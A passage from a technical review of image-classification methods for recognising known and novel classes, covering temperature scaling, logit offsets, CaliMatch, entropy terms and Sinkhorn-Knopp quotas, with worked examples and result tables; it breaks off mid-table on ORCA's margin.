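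Matching affects measurements of calibration in the same way. If the 46 misclassified frogs had an average confidence of 0.80, standard matching would count them all as correct, and the classifier would appear underconfident by 20 points. With the known output fixed, they are all wrong, and the classifier is overconfident by 80 points. Matching has less effect on the previous section's comparison of SimGCD's confidence and accuracy on CUB. In Wang and colleagues' own run of SimGCD, accuracy was 8.6 points higher on known bird species than on novel ones with standard matching, and 6.7 points higher with known outputs fixed.

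## Rescaling and shifting scores after or during training

The corrections that need the least computation leave the trained network as it is and change only its scores. Dividing every logit by a temperature changes how confident the classifier is, while subtracting a constant from the known classes' logits can change which class it picks. Suppose an image gets a logit of 2.0 for one known class, 1.8 for a novel class and 0 for another known class. Dividing all three by 2 leaves the first known class with the highest score, but subtracting 0.5 from the known classes' logits lowers them to 1.5 and −0.5, so the classifier picks the novel class.

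| Operation | First known class | Novel class | Second known class | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.07 | Known |
| Temperature of 2 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.16 | Known |
| Subtract 0.3 from both known logits | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.06 | Novel |

If the image really belongs to the novel class, no temperature can correct the prediction, because 2.0 remains larger than 1.8 when both are divided by the same positive number. Any offset above 0.2 corrects it. An offset can therefore correct false-known errors and the inflated share of known-class predictions they cause, while a temperature can only correct confidence that is too high or too low. Neither helps when the classifier confuses two known classes or two novel ones, because both preserve the order of scores within each group.

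An offset also needs an open head. On a closed head it would lower every logit by the same amount, which the softmax ignores.

### Fitting a temperature

Temperature scaling keeps the network fixed and chooses the $T$ that minimises cross-entropy on labelled images held out from training. Guo and colleagues found that adjusting this one number was often enough to calibrate a network. It lowered the expected calibration error of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and of a network that classifies 200 bird species from 9.2% to 1.9%. Multiplying the logits by a full matrix, which includes temperature scaling as a special case, raised the calibration error on CIFAR-100 to 25.5%. With 100 classes the matrix has 10,000 entries, too many to fit on 5,000 held-out images.

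Mattei and Loureiro prove that the fit has a single best temperature if the classifier gets at least one held-out image wrong. If it gets them all right, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, which drives the confidence of every prediction towards 1. This can easily happen when labels are scarce. A classifier that is 98% accurate on known classes has a 67% chance of making no mistakes on 20 held-out images. The fitted temperature would then make it certain about novel images too. One remedy Mattei and Loureiro suggest is to forbid temperatures below 1.

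Temperature scaling doesn't assume equal class sizes, but Mattei and Loureiro warn that changing the temperature can shift average class probabilities in unexpected ways. In the three-logit example, the two known classes have a total probability of 0.58 at $T=1$ and 0.60 at both $T=2$ and $T=0.5$. An estimate of the known share made by averaging probabilities would therefore increase whether the temperature was raised or lowered.

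### An offset between known and novel classes

The offset comes from generalized zero-shot learning, where a classifier has no training images of the novel classes and instead scores each one using a description, such as a list of visual attributes. Researchers had usually tested these classifiers on novel classes alone. In *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*, Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016) made them choose among known and novel classes together.

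On a dataset of 40 known and 10 novel kinds of animal, the most accurate of five methods classified 73.4% of novel images correctly when it could choose only novel classes. With all 50 classes available, this fell to 0.4%, while accuracy on known classes stayed at 81.0%. The classifier could still tell the novel animals apart, but it almost never scored a novel class above all the known ones.

Chao and colleagues therefore subtract a constant $\gamma$ from the scores of the known classes:

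$$\hat y=\arg\max_c\;\bigl(f_c(x)-\gamma\,\mathbf 1[c\text{ is known}]\bigr).$$

This method is called calibrated stacking, although it doesn't make confidence match accuracy. Each value of the offset $\gamma$ gives one accuracy on known classes and one on novel classes, and plotting these pairs gives a trade-off curve. The curve runs from predicting only known classes to predicting only novel ones. Accuracy on each group is highest at the end where the classifier predicts only that group, reaching 81.0% on known classes and 73.4% on novel ones in this case.

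The area under the curve measures how well a classifier can handle both known and novel classes. With its settings tuned for this measure, the same method scored 0.58. Two more elaborate approaches, which first decide whether an image is novel and then classify it within the chosen group, scored only 0.42 and 0.37.

The curve doesn't determine which $\gamma$ to use. To choose one, Chao and colleagues suggest maximising an F-score that balances the two accuracies, or assuming a probability that an image is from a known class. The accuracies can be estimated by treating some known classes as novel. To tune their models, they split the known classes into five sets and treated each set in turn as novel.

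The choice of criterion matters, as these invented accuracies show. The F-score here is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies.

| Offset | Known accuracy | Novel accuracy | F-score | Overall accuracy, 90% known | Overall accuracy, one third known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.64 | **0.86** | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.65 | **0.74** | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | **0.73** |

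Each criterion gives a different offset. The F-score doesn't require equal class sizes, but it gives the known and novel groups equal weight however common each is. If novel images are rare, an offset chosen by F-score can lose more correct predictions than it gains.

When a classifier is calibrated on one mix of known and novel inputs, Bayes' rule gives the offset needed for a different mix. The two-score classifier from the section on class proportions gives inputs a probability of 0.8 or 0.2 of being known, and is calibrated when half of them are known. If only a third are known, the prior odds of a known class halve, so the right offset is $\ln 2=0.69$. The scores become 0.67 and 0.11, and their average over the inputs falls from 44% to the true 33.3%. Counting the inputs predicted to be known still gives 40%, because neither score crosses one half.

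Held-out known images alone can't determine the offset $\gamma$. For a known image, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to $\gamma$ is the total probability of the novel classes, which is always positive. The loss therefore keeps falling as $\gamma$ decreases, so minimising it favours the known classes without limit.

### Shifting each class by its average prediction

DebiasPL, the method that Wang, Wu and colleagues proposed for the skewed pseudo-labels they had found in FixMatch and CLIP, replaces the single constant with a separate offset for each class. During training, it keeps a running average $\hat p_k$ of the probability that the model gives each class on unlabelled images. It then computes pseudo-labels from the shifted logits

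$$\tilde z_k=z_k-\lambda\log\hat p_k .$$

The strength $\lambda$ is 0.5 by default. If one class has an average probability of 0.20 and another 0.05, the first class's logit falls by $0.5\ln 4=0.69$ relative to the second's, which halves its odds against the second. DebiasPL also adds a margin to the training loss that favours rarely predicted classes.

On CIFAR-10 with four labelled images per class, the shift alone raised FixMatch's accuracy from 86.1% to 93.3%, and adding the margin raised it to 94.6%. Late in training, the average predictions were almost equal across classes, as they should be on this balanced dataset.

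Wang, Wu and colleagues present it as an advantage that DebiasPL needs no information about class sizes. But the shift changes the predictions unless all classes have the same average probability, so the method implicitly favours equal class sizes. Suppose 80% of the images are cats and 20% are dogs, and a perfectly calibrated classifier has exactly those average probabilities. The shift still doubles the odds of dog. An image with a 0.60 probability of cat drops to 0.43 and gets the pseudo-label dog, although cat was the better guess. The effect is mild, however. An image with a 0.95 probability of cat drops only to 0.90 and keeps its label.

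Tests on unequal classes don't rule out this preference for equal class sizes. Wang, Wu and colleagues used versions of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class was up to 200 times the size of the smallest. With labelled images in that ratio, DebiasPL raised FixMatch's accuracy from 62.3% to 71.4% when the unlabelled images were equally unbalanced, and from 72.1% to 83.5% when they were balanced. A preference for equal sizes would produce a larger gain on balanced data. It could also produce the gain on unbalanced data, because the usual test set for this benchmark has equal numbers of images per class, so shifting predictions towards rare classes can raise accuracy.

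The exact strength, $\lambda$, mattered little between 0.25 and 1. On a version with a ratio of 100 to 1, accuracy was between 79.5% and 80.6% for every tested value in that range, compared with 73.5% without DebiasPL. It fell to 77.7% at $\lambda=2$.

None of these semi-supervised tests included novel classes. With an open head, DebiasPL should help novel classes early in training, when the known outputs receive too much probability. On the standard CIFAR-10 split, it could later favour the known classes instead. Each novel class is twice as common as each known one among the unlabelled images, so if the average predictions matched these frequencies, the shift would multiply the odds of a known class against a novel one by $\sqrt2$ (about 1.4).

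### CaliMatch

Temperature scaling after training cannot prevent damage from overconfident pseudo-labels, because the network has already learned from them. *CaliMatch* (Bae, Kim and Do, 2025) therefore calibrates the model during training. It is designed for open-set semi-supervised learning, so it tries to reject novel images rather than sort them into classes.

CaliMatch puts a classifier and a detector of unknown classes on top of a shared network. The classifier has a closed head, which gives each known class $k$ a probability $p_k$. The detector has a separate yes-or-no classifier for each known class, which gives a probability $q_k$ that the image belongs to that class. CaliMatch calibrates both the classifier and the detector with label smoothing and a temperature.

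Label smoothing replaces a one-hot target with a less extreme one, such as 0.9 for the true class, and divides the rest among the other classes. Since the push on a logit is the target minus the predicted probability, it reaches zero at a confidence of 0.9 instead of 1, and the logits no longer have a reason to grow without limit. Ordinary label smoothing uses the same target for every image. CaliMatch sets it from the model's current accuracy:

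1. After each pass through the data, sort held-out labelled images into bins by confidence and compute the accuracy in each bin.
2. Find the bin that matches the model's confidence on a labelled training image.
3. Use that bin's accuracy as the target for the image's true class, and divide the rest equally among the other classes.

For example, if the model's confidence on a training image is 0.92, and it is right on 80% of the held-out images in the same confidence bin, the target is 0.8. With six known classes, the other five each get a target of 0.04.

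CaliMatch applies the smoothed loss to logits divided by a temperature, which starts at 1.5 and is learned along with the model's weights. It also applies the ordinary loss with one-hot labels to the undivided logits. The logits can therefore keep growing to fit the labels while the temperature keeps the calibrated confidence down. The detector has its own temperature and smoothing levels.

After a warm-up period, CaliMatch trains on an unlabelled image only if its calibrated probabilities pass two tests:

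$$\sum_k p_kq_k>0.5\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_k p_k>0.95 .$$

Suppose the classifier gives an unlabelled truck a 0.96 probability of being a horse. If an overconfident detector gives horse a score of 0.9, the sum is at least 0.86 and CaliMatch trains on the truck as a horse. If calibration lowers that score to 0.4, the sum is at most 0.42 and CaliMatch rejects the truck.

Raising the classifier's temperature can also keep the truck out. If five other classes share the remaining 0.04 equally, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowers the confidence from 0.96 to 0.83. Changing the temperature after training can't change the winning class, but changing it during training can affect which pseudo-labels pass the threshold and therefore what the network learns.

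**The theoretical argument.** Bae and colleagues first bound the probability $\varepsilon$ that a selected image is novel or has a wrong pseudo-label. If confidence differs from accuracy by at most $\eta$, and the two thresholds are $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, then

$$\varepsilon\le 1-\min(\tau_1,\tau_2)+\eta .$$

They then compare the gradient from all the selected images with the gradient from only those from known classes, using their true labels. Correct pseudo-labels contribute equally to both gradients, and each bad one adds a bounded error, so the difference is at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ times the number of selected images.

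The second step is broadly sound, since fewer bad pseudo-labels mean a smaller error. The first step gives no guarantee at the thresholds CaliMatch uses, because the lemma requires the smaller threshold to be at least $1-\eta$. With a threshold of 0.5, $\eta$ must be at least 0.5, which makes the bound at least 1. The argument also assumes calibration on the unlabelled mixture of known and novel images, but CaliMatch calibrates only on known images.

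**Accuracy and calibration error.** The experiments support the method better than the theory does. The table gives accuracy on test images from known classes, with the expected calibration error in brackets. Both are in percent, and 60% of the unlabelled images were novel. OpenMatch is almost the same method without calibration.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
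| Labelled images only | 85.8 (20.3) | 77.0 (12.1) | 60.2 (34.0) | 39.7 (51.3) |
| FixMatch | 94.2 (3.6) | 85.5 (11.6) | 64.7 (25.7) | 42.9 (40.8) |
| OpenMatch | 95.7 (2.6) | 86.2 (11.5) | 65.7 (25.6) | 44.0 (41.3) |
| CaliMatch, only detector calibrated | 96.1 (2.2) | 86.5 (10.8) | 66.2 (22.3) | 43.7 (34.1) |
| CaliMatch, only classifier calibrated | 96.2 (0.9) | 87.6 (3.8) | 67.0 (3.3) | 44.7 (25.0) |
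| CaliMatch | 96.6 (0.6) | 87.6 (2.9) | 68.6 (2.5) | 44.7 (23.3) |

The full CaliMatch method lowers calibration error far more than it raises accuracy. Calibrating the classifier accounts for most of both improvements. Calibrating the detector as well adds 1.6 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 but almost nothing on CIFAR-10 or TinyImageNet. On ImageNet, CaliMatch reached 63.0% accuracy with a calibration error of 2.8%, while OpenMatch reached 61.8% with an error of 4.1%.

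It wasn't the best method on every measure. With 30% novel images in CIFAR-10, SCOMatch was slightly more accurate (90.30% against 90.25%). MTC had a lower calibration error on TinyImageNet, but it was also less accurate.

Bae and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to better calibration, but their comparison on CIFAR-10 suggests that accuracy also depends on how a method calibrates, not only on how much it reduces calibration error. They added other calibration methods to OpenMatch, which alone had an accuracy of 86.2% and a calibration error of 11.5%. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, lowered the error to 6.0% and raised accuracy to 86.6%. A variant called RankMixup lowered the error only to 9.5% but raised accuracy to 87.1%. Fixed label smoothing of both the classifier and the detector lowered the error to 7.4%, but accuracy fell to 83.5% and training was unstable in those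 runs.

CaliMatch doesn't push predictions towards equal class sizes. But its bins pool all the known classes, so common classes would largely determine the smoothing levels for rare ones. This is untested, because CaliMatch's training sets had equal numbers of images per class.

### When the calibration images are all from known classes

A temperature fitted on known classes is not guaranteed to calibrate scores for novel ones. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out and test images come from the same distribution, and novel classes break that assumption. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison involving milder changes, in which both accuracy and calibration deteriorated as the data moved away from the training distribution.

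Such a temperature may achieve little, as the earlier worked case with 100 known and 100 novel images shows. Mean confidence was 0.92 on the known images and 0.70 on the novel ones, while accuracy was 0.90 on the known images and 0.50 on the novel ones. Suppose, for simplicity, that every image in a group has the group's mean confidence and that each prediction is a choice between two classes. A temperature of 1.11 then corrects the known group but lowers confidence on the novel group only to 0.68, which is still 18 points above its accuracy.

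Fitting a temperature on base classes can also worsen calibration on new ones. Prompt-tuned CLIP tends to be underconfident on base classes, so the fitted temperature would usually be below 1. This would also raise confidence on the new classes, where it is already too high.

Sharifdeen and colleagues note that temperature scaling often fails outside the distribution it was fitted on. Another method, DAC, sets the temperature for new classes from the distances between text vectors, but in their view it can't undo the distortions that tuning has already caused in those vectors. Their own method acts during tuning, partly by keeping the mean and spread of the text vectors close to those of the original CLIP. Across 11 datasets and seven tuning methods, they report lower calibration errors on both base and new classes than with the alternatives they tested, including temperature scaling.

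Bae and colleagues scored CaliMatch's detector on test sets that contain all classes, which partly tests whether calibration with known images carries over to novel ones. It carried over to some extent, as the detector's calibration error was 11.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 33.8% for OpenMatch, and 6.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 12.6%. These errors were calculated over known and novel images together, so opposite errors in the two groups may partly cancel.

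Better calibration hardly improved the detection of novel images. The F1 score for this task combines the share of novel images that the detector finds with the share of images it labels novel that really are. On CIFAR-100, CaliMatch scored 0.687 and OpenMatch scored 0.696. Calling every image novel would score 0.667, because half of the test images are novel. Both methods scored 0.88 on CIFAR-10, but that split is unusually easy because the known classes are the six animals and the novel classes are the four vehicles.

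With stand-ins for the novel classes, one could fit two temperatures, one for images that the classifier assigns to known classes and one for those it assigns to novel classes. This wouldn't change any prediction. Mattei and Loureiro proved that, among linear adjustments, only a single temperature preserves every prediction, but choosing the temperature by predicted group is not linear. In the worked case, the classifier was overconfident on images it assigned to known classes and underconfident on those it assigned to novel classes, so the first group needs a temperature above 1 and the second a temperature below 1. Confidence would then be realistic in both groups, but the 40 novel images assigned to known classes would still be misclassified.

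## Pushing predictions towards equal class sizes

DebiasPL favours equal class sizes only implicitly, but methods with an open head commonly use one of two techniques that do so explicitly. The first adds a loss term that rewards predictions whose average is spread evenly across classes. The second gives each class a fixed quota of pseudo-labels. Both also stop the model from assigning most images to a few classes during training.

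### Rewarding an even average prediction

For a batch $B$ of images, Wen and colleagues train SimGCD on its pseudo-labels with the loss

$$L=\frac1{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\ell(q_i,p_i)-\varepsilon H(\bar p) .$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy between an image's pseudo-label and its prediction, $\bar p$ is the average prediction over the batch, $H$ is the entropy, and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the second term. The loss uses the entropy of the average prediction, which can be high even if every individual prediction is certain. Three extreme classifiers for ten equally common classes show why the loss needs both terms.

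| Predictions | Cross-entropy | Entropy of the average | Loss at $\varepsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same class for every image, with certainty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal probabilities for every image | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 |
| One class per image, with certainty, each class equally often | 0 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

Without the entropy term, the useless first classifier does as well as the third. Training on labels keeps the classifier using its outputs for the known classes, but not its outputs for the novel ones.

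*ProtoGCD* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the two terms separately on CIFAR-100, adding them to training that already used labels and a loss that shapes the image features.

| Terms added | Known classes | Novel classes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 73.4% | 45.3% |
| Pseudo-labels | 71.9% | 53.7% |
| Entropy | 44.0% | 2.2% |
| Both | 79.6% | 79.9% |

The entropy term performs very badly alone, probably because flat predictions satisfy it, as in the second row of the previous table. Combined with pseudo-labels, it adds 26 points on novel classes.

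The gradient shows which images the term moves. If an image is torn between two outputs, the term's push on the first is

$$\varepsilon\,p_1p_2\log\frac{\bar p_2}{\bar p_1} .$$

(This omits the factor $1/|B|$, which the pseudo-label term shares.) Suppose the bird output's average probability is twice that of a novel output, and an image of a frog gets 0.6 for bird and 0.4 for the novel output. At $\varepsilon=1$, the entropy term pushes bird down by 0.24 × 0.69 = 0.17. SimGCD's sharpened pseudo-label pushes it up by only 0.13, so the frog's prediction moves towards the novel output. For an image of a real bird at 0.95, the entropy term pushes bird down by 0.03 and the pseudo-label pushes it up by 0.05, so the prediction stays with bird. The entropy term mostly moves the predictions of undecided images, which is useful when those images are mostly novel.

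Ma and colleagues prove that the term amounts to assuming equal class sizes. With $K$ classes and $U$ the uniform distribution,

$$H(\bar p)=\log K-\text{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,U),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only if $\bar p$ equals $U$. Maximising the entropy therefore minimises the distance to equal shares. This is the same kind of penalty that ORCA uses with an equal prior.

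### Giving each class a quota

The second device is stricter. It takes the predictions for a batch and looks for the pseudo-labels that fit them best, subject to two conditions. Each image must have probabilities that add up to one, and each class must receive a fixed total. This is an optimal transport problem, and the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm solves an approximate version of it by simple rescaling:

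1. Multiply each class's column of probabilities by a number that makes it add up to the quota.
2. Multiply each image's row by a number that makes it add up to one.
3. Repeat, because the second step slightly disturbs the column totals.

This example has four images and two outputs, one known and one novel, each with a quota of two images. The classifier favours the known output for all four images. Each table cell gives the known output first.

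| Image | Prediction | Columns scaled | Rows scaled | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.53, 0.40 | 0.57, 0.43 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.47, 0.60 | 0.44, 0.56 | 0.41, 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.80 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.31, 0.69 |
| Total | 3.00, 1.00 | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.09, 1.91 | 2.00, 2.00 |

The algorithm has multiplied every image's odds of being known by the same factor, 0.30. Subtracting 1.2 from the known logit would have the same effect, so Sinkhorn-Knopp is a way of choosing the previous section's offsets, one per class, with new values for each batch. The images that switch from known to novel are the ones with the least confident known predictions. If images 3 and 4 are frogs, the quota has corrected two false-known errors. But if only image 4 is a frog, the quota has replaced a correct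 prediction for image 3 with a wrong pseudo-label, and it would have done so even if the classifier had been 99% sure of all four predictions.

DebiasPL also shifts each class's logit, but it doesn't enforce a total. When Wen and colleagues adapted it to category discovery, it reached 60.9% on CIFAR-100 and 30.1% on Herbarium 19, compared with 80.1% and 44.0% for SimGCD. They suspect that altering logits by hand works less well for novel classes than a penalty the model can adjust to through training. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't confirm that explanation.

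### Quotas in TRSSL

TRSSL, the method proposed in *Towards Realistic Semi-Supervised Learning*, applies Sinkhorn-Knopp to the unlabelled images in each batch. The user supplies a class prior, so the quotas can be unequal. Unequal quotas are hard to assign to novel classes, because nobody knows in advance which output will represent which class. TRSSL therefore ranks the outputs by average predicted probability and gives larger quotas to the higher-ranked ones.

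Before scaling, TRSSL raises the predictions to a power that controls how decisive the pseudo-labels are. The paper sets this power to 0.05, which would put between 0.49 and 0.51 on the known output for all four images in the example, making their pseudo-labels almost useless. The intended power is probably 1/0.05 = 20. With that power, after three rounds, the first two images would be labelled known and the last two novel, with a probability of 0.63 for image 3's label and above 0.99 for the others.

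After three rounds of scaling, the pseudo-label for one altered copy of an image becomes the target for another copy. If a novel class has a probability above 0.5 in the pseudo-label, TRSSL replaces the soft pseudo-label with a hard one to encourage confidence in novel classes. Images assigned to known classes keep soft pseudo-labels. Without this asymmetry, accuracy on the novel classes of CIFAR-100 fell from 52.1% to 46.6%, while accuracy on known classes rose from 68.5% to 69.4%.

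With labels for 10% of the known-class images, TRSSL beat ORCA by 16.0 points on the known classes of CIFAR-100 and by 20.3 on the novel ones. The swaps described earlier don't raise these scores, because any novel image assigned to a known class counts as an error. OwMatch uses a conditional form of the same self-labelling.

### When the classes really differ in size

Suppose four classes have true shares of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. The average predictions of a perfect, fully confident classifier match these shares and have an entropy of 1.11. Equal shares would give $\log 4=1.39$, so the entropy term penalises the perfect classifier by $0.28\,\varepsilon$ compared with one whose average predictions are equal across classes.

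Equal quotas also cause errors more directly. Out of 100 images, the largest class has 55 but may receive only 25 pseudo-labels, so at least 30 pseudo-labels must be wrong.

TRSSL's experiments on unbalanced versions of CIFAR-100 measure how much a wrong prior hurts performance. The ratio in the table is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest.

| Ratio | Quotas | Known classes | Novel classes | All |
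|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | Equal | 48.4% | 28.6% | 38.9% |
| 10 to 1 | True shares | 50.5% | 30.8% | 41.0% |
| 20 to 1 | Equal | 44.4% | 22.9% | 33.8% |
| 20 to 1 | True shares | 48.8% | 24.6% | 36.9% |

The equal prior lowered accuracy by 2.1 points at an imbalance of 10 to 1 and by 3.1 points at 20 to 1. These losses are surprisingly small, given that when class sizes fall off exponentially, as in these datasets, equal quotas force about 27% of pseudo-labels to be wrong at 10 to 1 and about 34% at 20 to 1. One likely reason is that the classifier was wrong on about 60% of images even with the true class shares, so many of the pseudo-labels that the quotas made wrong would have been wrong anyway. A more accurate classifier could therefore lose more accuracy.

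### Balanced datasets and unbalanced batches

Equal shares can be the wrong target even for a balanced dataset. In the standard CIFAR-10 split, each known class has half as many unlabelled images as each novel class. Whether this imbalance matters depends on which images a method averages its predictions over.

| Images in the average | True known share | Each known class | Each novel class |
|---|---|---|---|
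| All images, drawn at random | 50.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Half labelled, half unlabelled | 66.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Unlabelled only | 33.3% | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Equal shares are right in the first case. They favour known classes in the third case and novel classes, quite strongly, in the second. If half the batch consists of labelled images that the classifier correctly assigns to known classes, it can reach equal shares only by assigning every unlabelled image to a novel class.

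SimGCD and ProtoGCD both average over the whole batch, including labelled images, so the usual criticism doesn't automatically apply to them. Wen and colleagues don't specify how a batch mixes labelled and unlabelled images, so their method could fall under either of the first two rows. The middle row would fit the finding by Guo, Song and Wang that SimGCD leans towards novel classes on CIFAR-10, but other explanations are possible.

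The criticism does apply to methods that average over unlabelled images alone. *RaGCD* (2026), which groups objects using photographs and 3D point clouds, computes its entropy term this way. The criticism would also apply to TRSSL if it used equal quotas. On CIFAR-10, equal quotas would give known-class pseudo-labels to at least 5% of the novel images if 10% of known-class images had labels, and to at least 25% if half of them did.

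TRSSL's main experiments use 10% labels, where equal quotas differ little from the true class shares of the unlabelled data. In additional experiments with 50% labels on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the paper raises the softmax temperature from 0.1 to 0.2 to counter a stronger bias towards known classes, which it attributes to the larger number of labels per class. Equal quotas would also push predictions towards known classes, but the paper's formula specifies the true shares, which would avoid this problem.

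### Does a soft penalty force equal counts?

Ma and colleagues found that removing the entropy term lowered ProtoGCD's accuracy on Herbarium 19 from 44.5% to 29.4%, even though the term ought to suit this dataset badly because its species have very different numbers of images. Accuracy was 36.2% at a weight of 0.1 and highest at a weight of about 2, which was also the best weight on most of the balanced datasets.

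They offer two explanations. One is that the term is a soft penalty, which, unlike a quota, can be balanced against the rest of the loss. The other is that the term acts on average probabilities, whereas class size is the number of images assigned to each class. The two can differ when the classifier is less confident in novel classes.

The four-class example supports the second point more strongly than the paper does. Suppose the classifier is certain about every image from the three smaller classes. For each image of the largest class, it gives probabilities of 0.45 to the correct class, 0.18 to the third and 0.36 to the fourth. All four averages are 0.25, so the entropy is at its maximum, but the classifier still gets every image right.

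Whatever the class sizes, the predictions can be balanced across classes while the correct class keeps the highest probability on every image. If a class makes up more than $1/K$ of the images, its total probability must be $1/K$, and the rest goes to smaller classes. Each smaller class receives less than $1/K$ from the larger class's images, because its own images already supply part of its $1/K$ total.

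An entropy term with the wrong prior can worsen calibration without changing the predicted classes. In the example, accuracy is 1 but mean confidence is 0.70, so the classifier is underconfident by 30 percentage points overall and by 55 on the largest class.

Training won't normally go that far, because the pseudo-labels counteract the entropy term. Suppose the classifier is almost certain about an image and gives another output a small probability $p_j$. The pseudo-label pushes that output down by about $p_j$, and the entropy term pushes it up by $\varepsilon p_j\log(\bar p_{\text{lead}}/\bar p_j)$. The output rises only if the leading class's average probability $\bar p_{\text{lead}}$ is more than $e^{1/\varepsilon}$ times the output's own average $\bar p_j$, a factor of 2.7 at $\varepsilon=1$ and 1.6 at $\varepsilon=2$.

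ProtoGCD multiplies its pseudo-label loss by 0.65, which changes the factor to $e^{0.65/\varepsilon}$. At the preferred weight of 2, the factor is only 1.4, so the term disturbs confident predictions on a dataset as uneven as Herbarium 19. At a weight of 0.1, the factor is about 665, so the term does not disturb confident predictions unless a class is almost unused. Even at this weight, it brought 6.8 of the 15.1 points added by the full term. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping outputs in use rather than from making class sizes equal.

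The explanation based on lower confidence in novel classes fits Herbarium 19 less well. Known species make up 49.9% of the classes and 51.8% of the images, including labelled ones. If batches are drawn at random, giving each class an equal share of the predictions therefore produces nearly the right totals for known and novel species. The mismatch is within each group, because some species are common and others are rare.

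Wen and colleagues provide better evidence that the term doesn't force equal counts. When they gave SimGCD more outputs than there were classes, the number it actively used stayed close to the true number of classes, whereas equal counts would have required using all of them. With twice as many outputs as classes, accuracy on the 100-class ImageNet subset was 80.9%, compared with 83.0% with the correct number.

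Ma and colleagues also cite UNO's poor result on Herbarium 19 as a sign that strict quotas do damage, but unequal class sizes can't explain UNO's weakness. UNO, which uses Sinkhorn-Knopp with equal totals, did even worse relative to SimGCD on CUB, where the classes are balanced. Its adapted version scored 28.3% on Herbarium 19, about 64% of SimGCD's accuracy, and 35.1% on CUB, only 58% of SimGCD's accuracy.

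The 15-point gain needs some caution because it was measured with standard Hungarian matching, which can count false-known errors on Herbarium 19 as correct. A more basic limit is that the experiment compares an equal prior only with no prior, not with one that matches the real class sizes. TRSSL's experiments include that comparison, and the true prior was better than the equal one by two or three points. The datasets and methods differ, but the two results are compatible, since an equal prior can be far better than none and still be worse than the true one.

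### Too strong a penalty

On Herbarium 19, Wen and colleagues found that the entropy term could bring predicted class sizes closer to the true, unequal ones. This makes sense if the predictions were initially more unequal than the true sizes. Suppose the four-class classifier initially assigns shares of 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 and 0, which have an entropy of 0.61. Raising the entropy towards 1.11 moves the shares closer to the true ones, and raising it further moves them away again.

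On the balanced ImageNet subset, by contrast, too strong a term made the predicted class sizes more uneven. Wen and colleagues report this as a curiosity, without explaining it. Chance variation between batches may be part of the reason. In a batch of 128 random images from 100 equally common classes, about 28 classes don't appear and others appear several times. A perfect, fully confident classifier would have an average entropy of about 4.2 per batch, but the maximum is 4.6, so the term penalises it in almost every batch. On Herbarium 19, the batch has fewer images than there are species. Confident predictions can reach an entropy of at most $\log 128=4.85$, well short of the 6.53 for equal shares over 683 species, so the classifier can get closer only by being less certain about individual images.

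Setting the weight too high also lowers accuracy. Ma and colleagues report that it interferes with learning from pseudo-labels, and Wen and colleagues report that it can limit recognition of novel classes when the number of outputs is correct. But with too many outputs, a higher weight made SimGCD more robust.

The entropy term may also reduce accuracy on known classes. SimGCD's accuracy on these classes falls after an early peak, and *Solving the Catastrophic Forgetting Problem in Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) attributes the decline to the term, because nothing in it protects what the classifier has already learned about them. But in ProtoGCD, accuracy on the known classes of CIFAR-100 was 82.9% with the term and 71.8% without it, so removing it altogether would be a poor way to protect them.

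## Margins, thresholds and sample weights during training

An equal-size term acts on the average prediction, whereas other methods change how strongly particular images train the model. Some weaken the signal from labels so that the model learns the known classes more slowly, while others admit more novel images to training or give them more weight. Nearly all also keep an equal-size term in the loss, and in some ablations that term matters more than the change the method introduces.

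### ORCA's margin

ORCA dates from 2021 and later methods have overtaken it, but several of them build on its central idea. In the labelled loss, Cao and colleagues add a bonus to the score of the true class $y$:

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s(z_y+\lambda\bar u)}}{e^{s(z_y+\lambda\bar u)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s z_j}},\qquad \bar u=\frac1{N_u}\sum_i\bigl(1-\max_k p_{i,k}\bigr).$$

Here the scores $z$ are cosine similarities, the scale $s$ is 10 and the strength $\lambda$ is 1. The bonus depends on $\bar u$, the average uncertainty over all unlabelled images, which ORCA recomputes before each pass through the data. Papers call this bonus a negative margin because an ordinary margin subtracts from the true class's score to force a larger lead. The bonus makes the loss behave as if the network had already learned much of the label. The table shows the effect on a labelled image whose true class leads nine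 other classes by 0.2 in similarity.

| Average uncertainty | Added to the true logit | Probability used in the loss | Push on the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Early in training, predictions are nearly uniform, so uncertainty is close to its maximum and the labelled loss has almost no effect. The labels still contribute through ORCA's pairwise loss, which pairs each labelled image with another of the same class. As the model becomes more confident on unlabelled images, the bonus shrinks and the labelled loss approaches ordinary cross-entropy.

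Cao and colleagues compared this shrinking bonus with fixed ones on CIFAR-100, using 50 known and 50 novel classes.

| Margin | Known classes | Novel classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 32.0% |
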